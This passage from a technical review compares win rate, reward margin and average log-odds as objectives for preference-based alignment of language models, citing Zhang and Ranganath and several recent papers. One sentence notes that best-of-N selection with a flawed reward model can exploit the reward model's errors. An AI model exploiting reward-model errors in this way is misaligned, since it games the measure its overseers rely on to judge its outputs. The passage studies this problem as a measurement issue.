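Optimising win rate directly is harder than measuring it. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B on the Helpful and Harmless prompts, treating a judge model's preferences as the true ones. RLHF with a learned reward model won 55% to 70% of comparisons with the starting model, depending on β. A version that used the judge's preferences directly won only 42% to 55%. Better information about preferences did not help, perhaps because this version scored each response against only one random competing response, which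 makes the training signal noisier. Across all the variants, the amount by which each reduced its own training loss predicted win rate better than the choice of h or β did. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate even when training with DPO.

A practical objection to win rate is that it depends on the judge and on how the model generates text. *MixDPO* (2026) therefore also reports the raw margin on human-labelled pairs, which is the same each time it is computed. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) agrees that win rate is often the more natural goal for subjective preferences, but notes that using a flawed reward model to choose the best of many responses can still exploit the reward model's errors.

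Win rate also ignores how much better the winner is. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) shows that when rewards are random, an option can win 90% of comparisons and still have the lower average reward, for example if it is slightly better nine times out of ten and much worse the tenth. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) evaluates methods by users' average utility because a vote does not distinguish a strong preference from a near tie.

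Zhang and Ranganath can reply that average utility requires assumptions beyond the comparisons, but their result leaves h open, and the choice of h can reverse which of two models ranks higher. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, while another has a 99% chance on half the prompts and a 20% chance on the rest. The first model has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% to 59.5%, but the second has much higher average log-odds, 1.60 to 0.41. Under Bradley–Terry, average log-odds measure the average reward gap.
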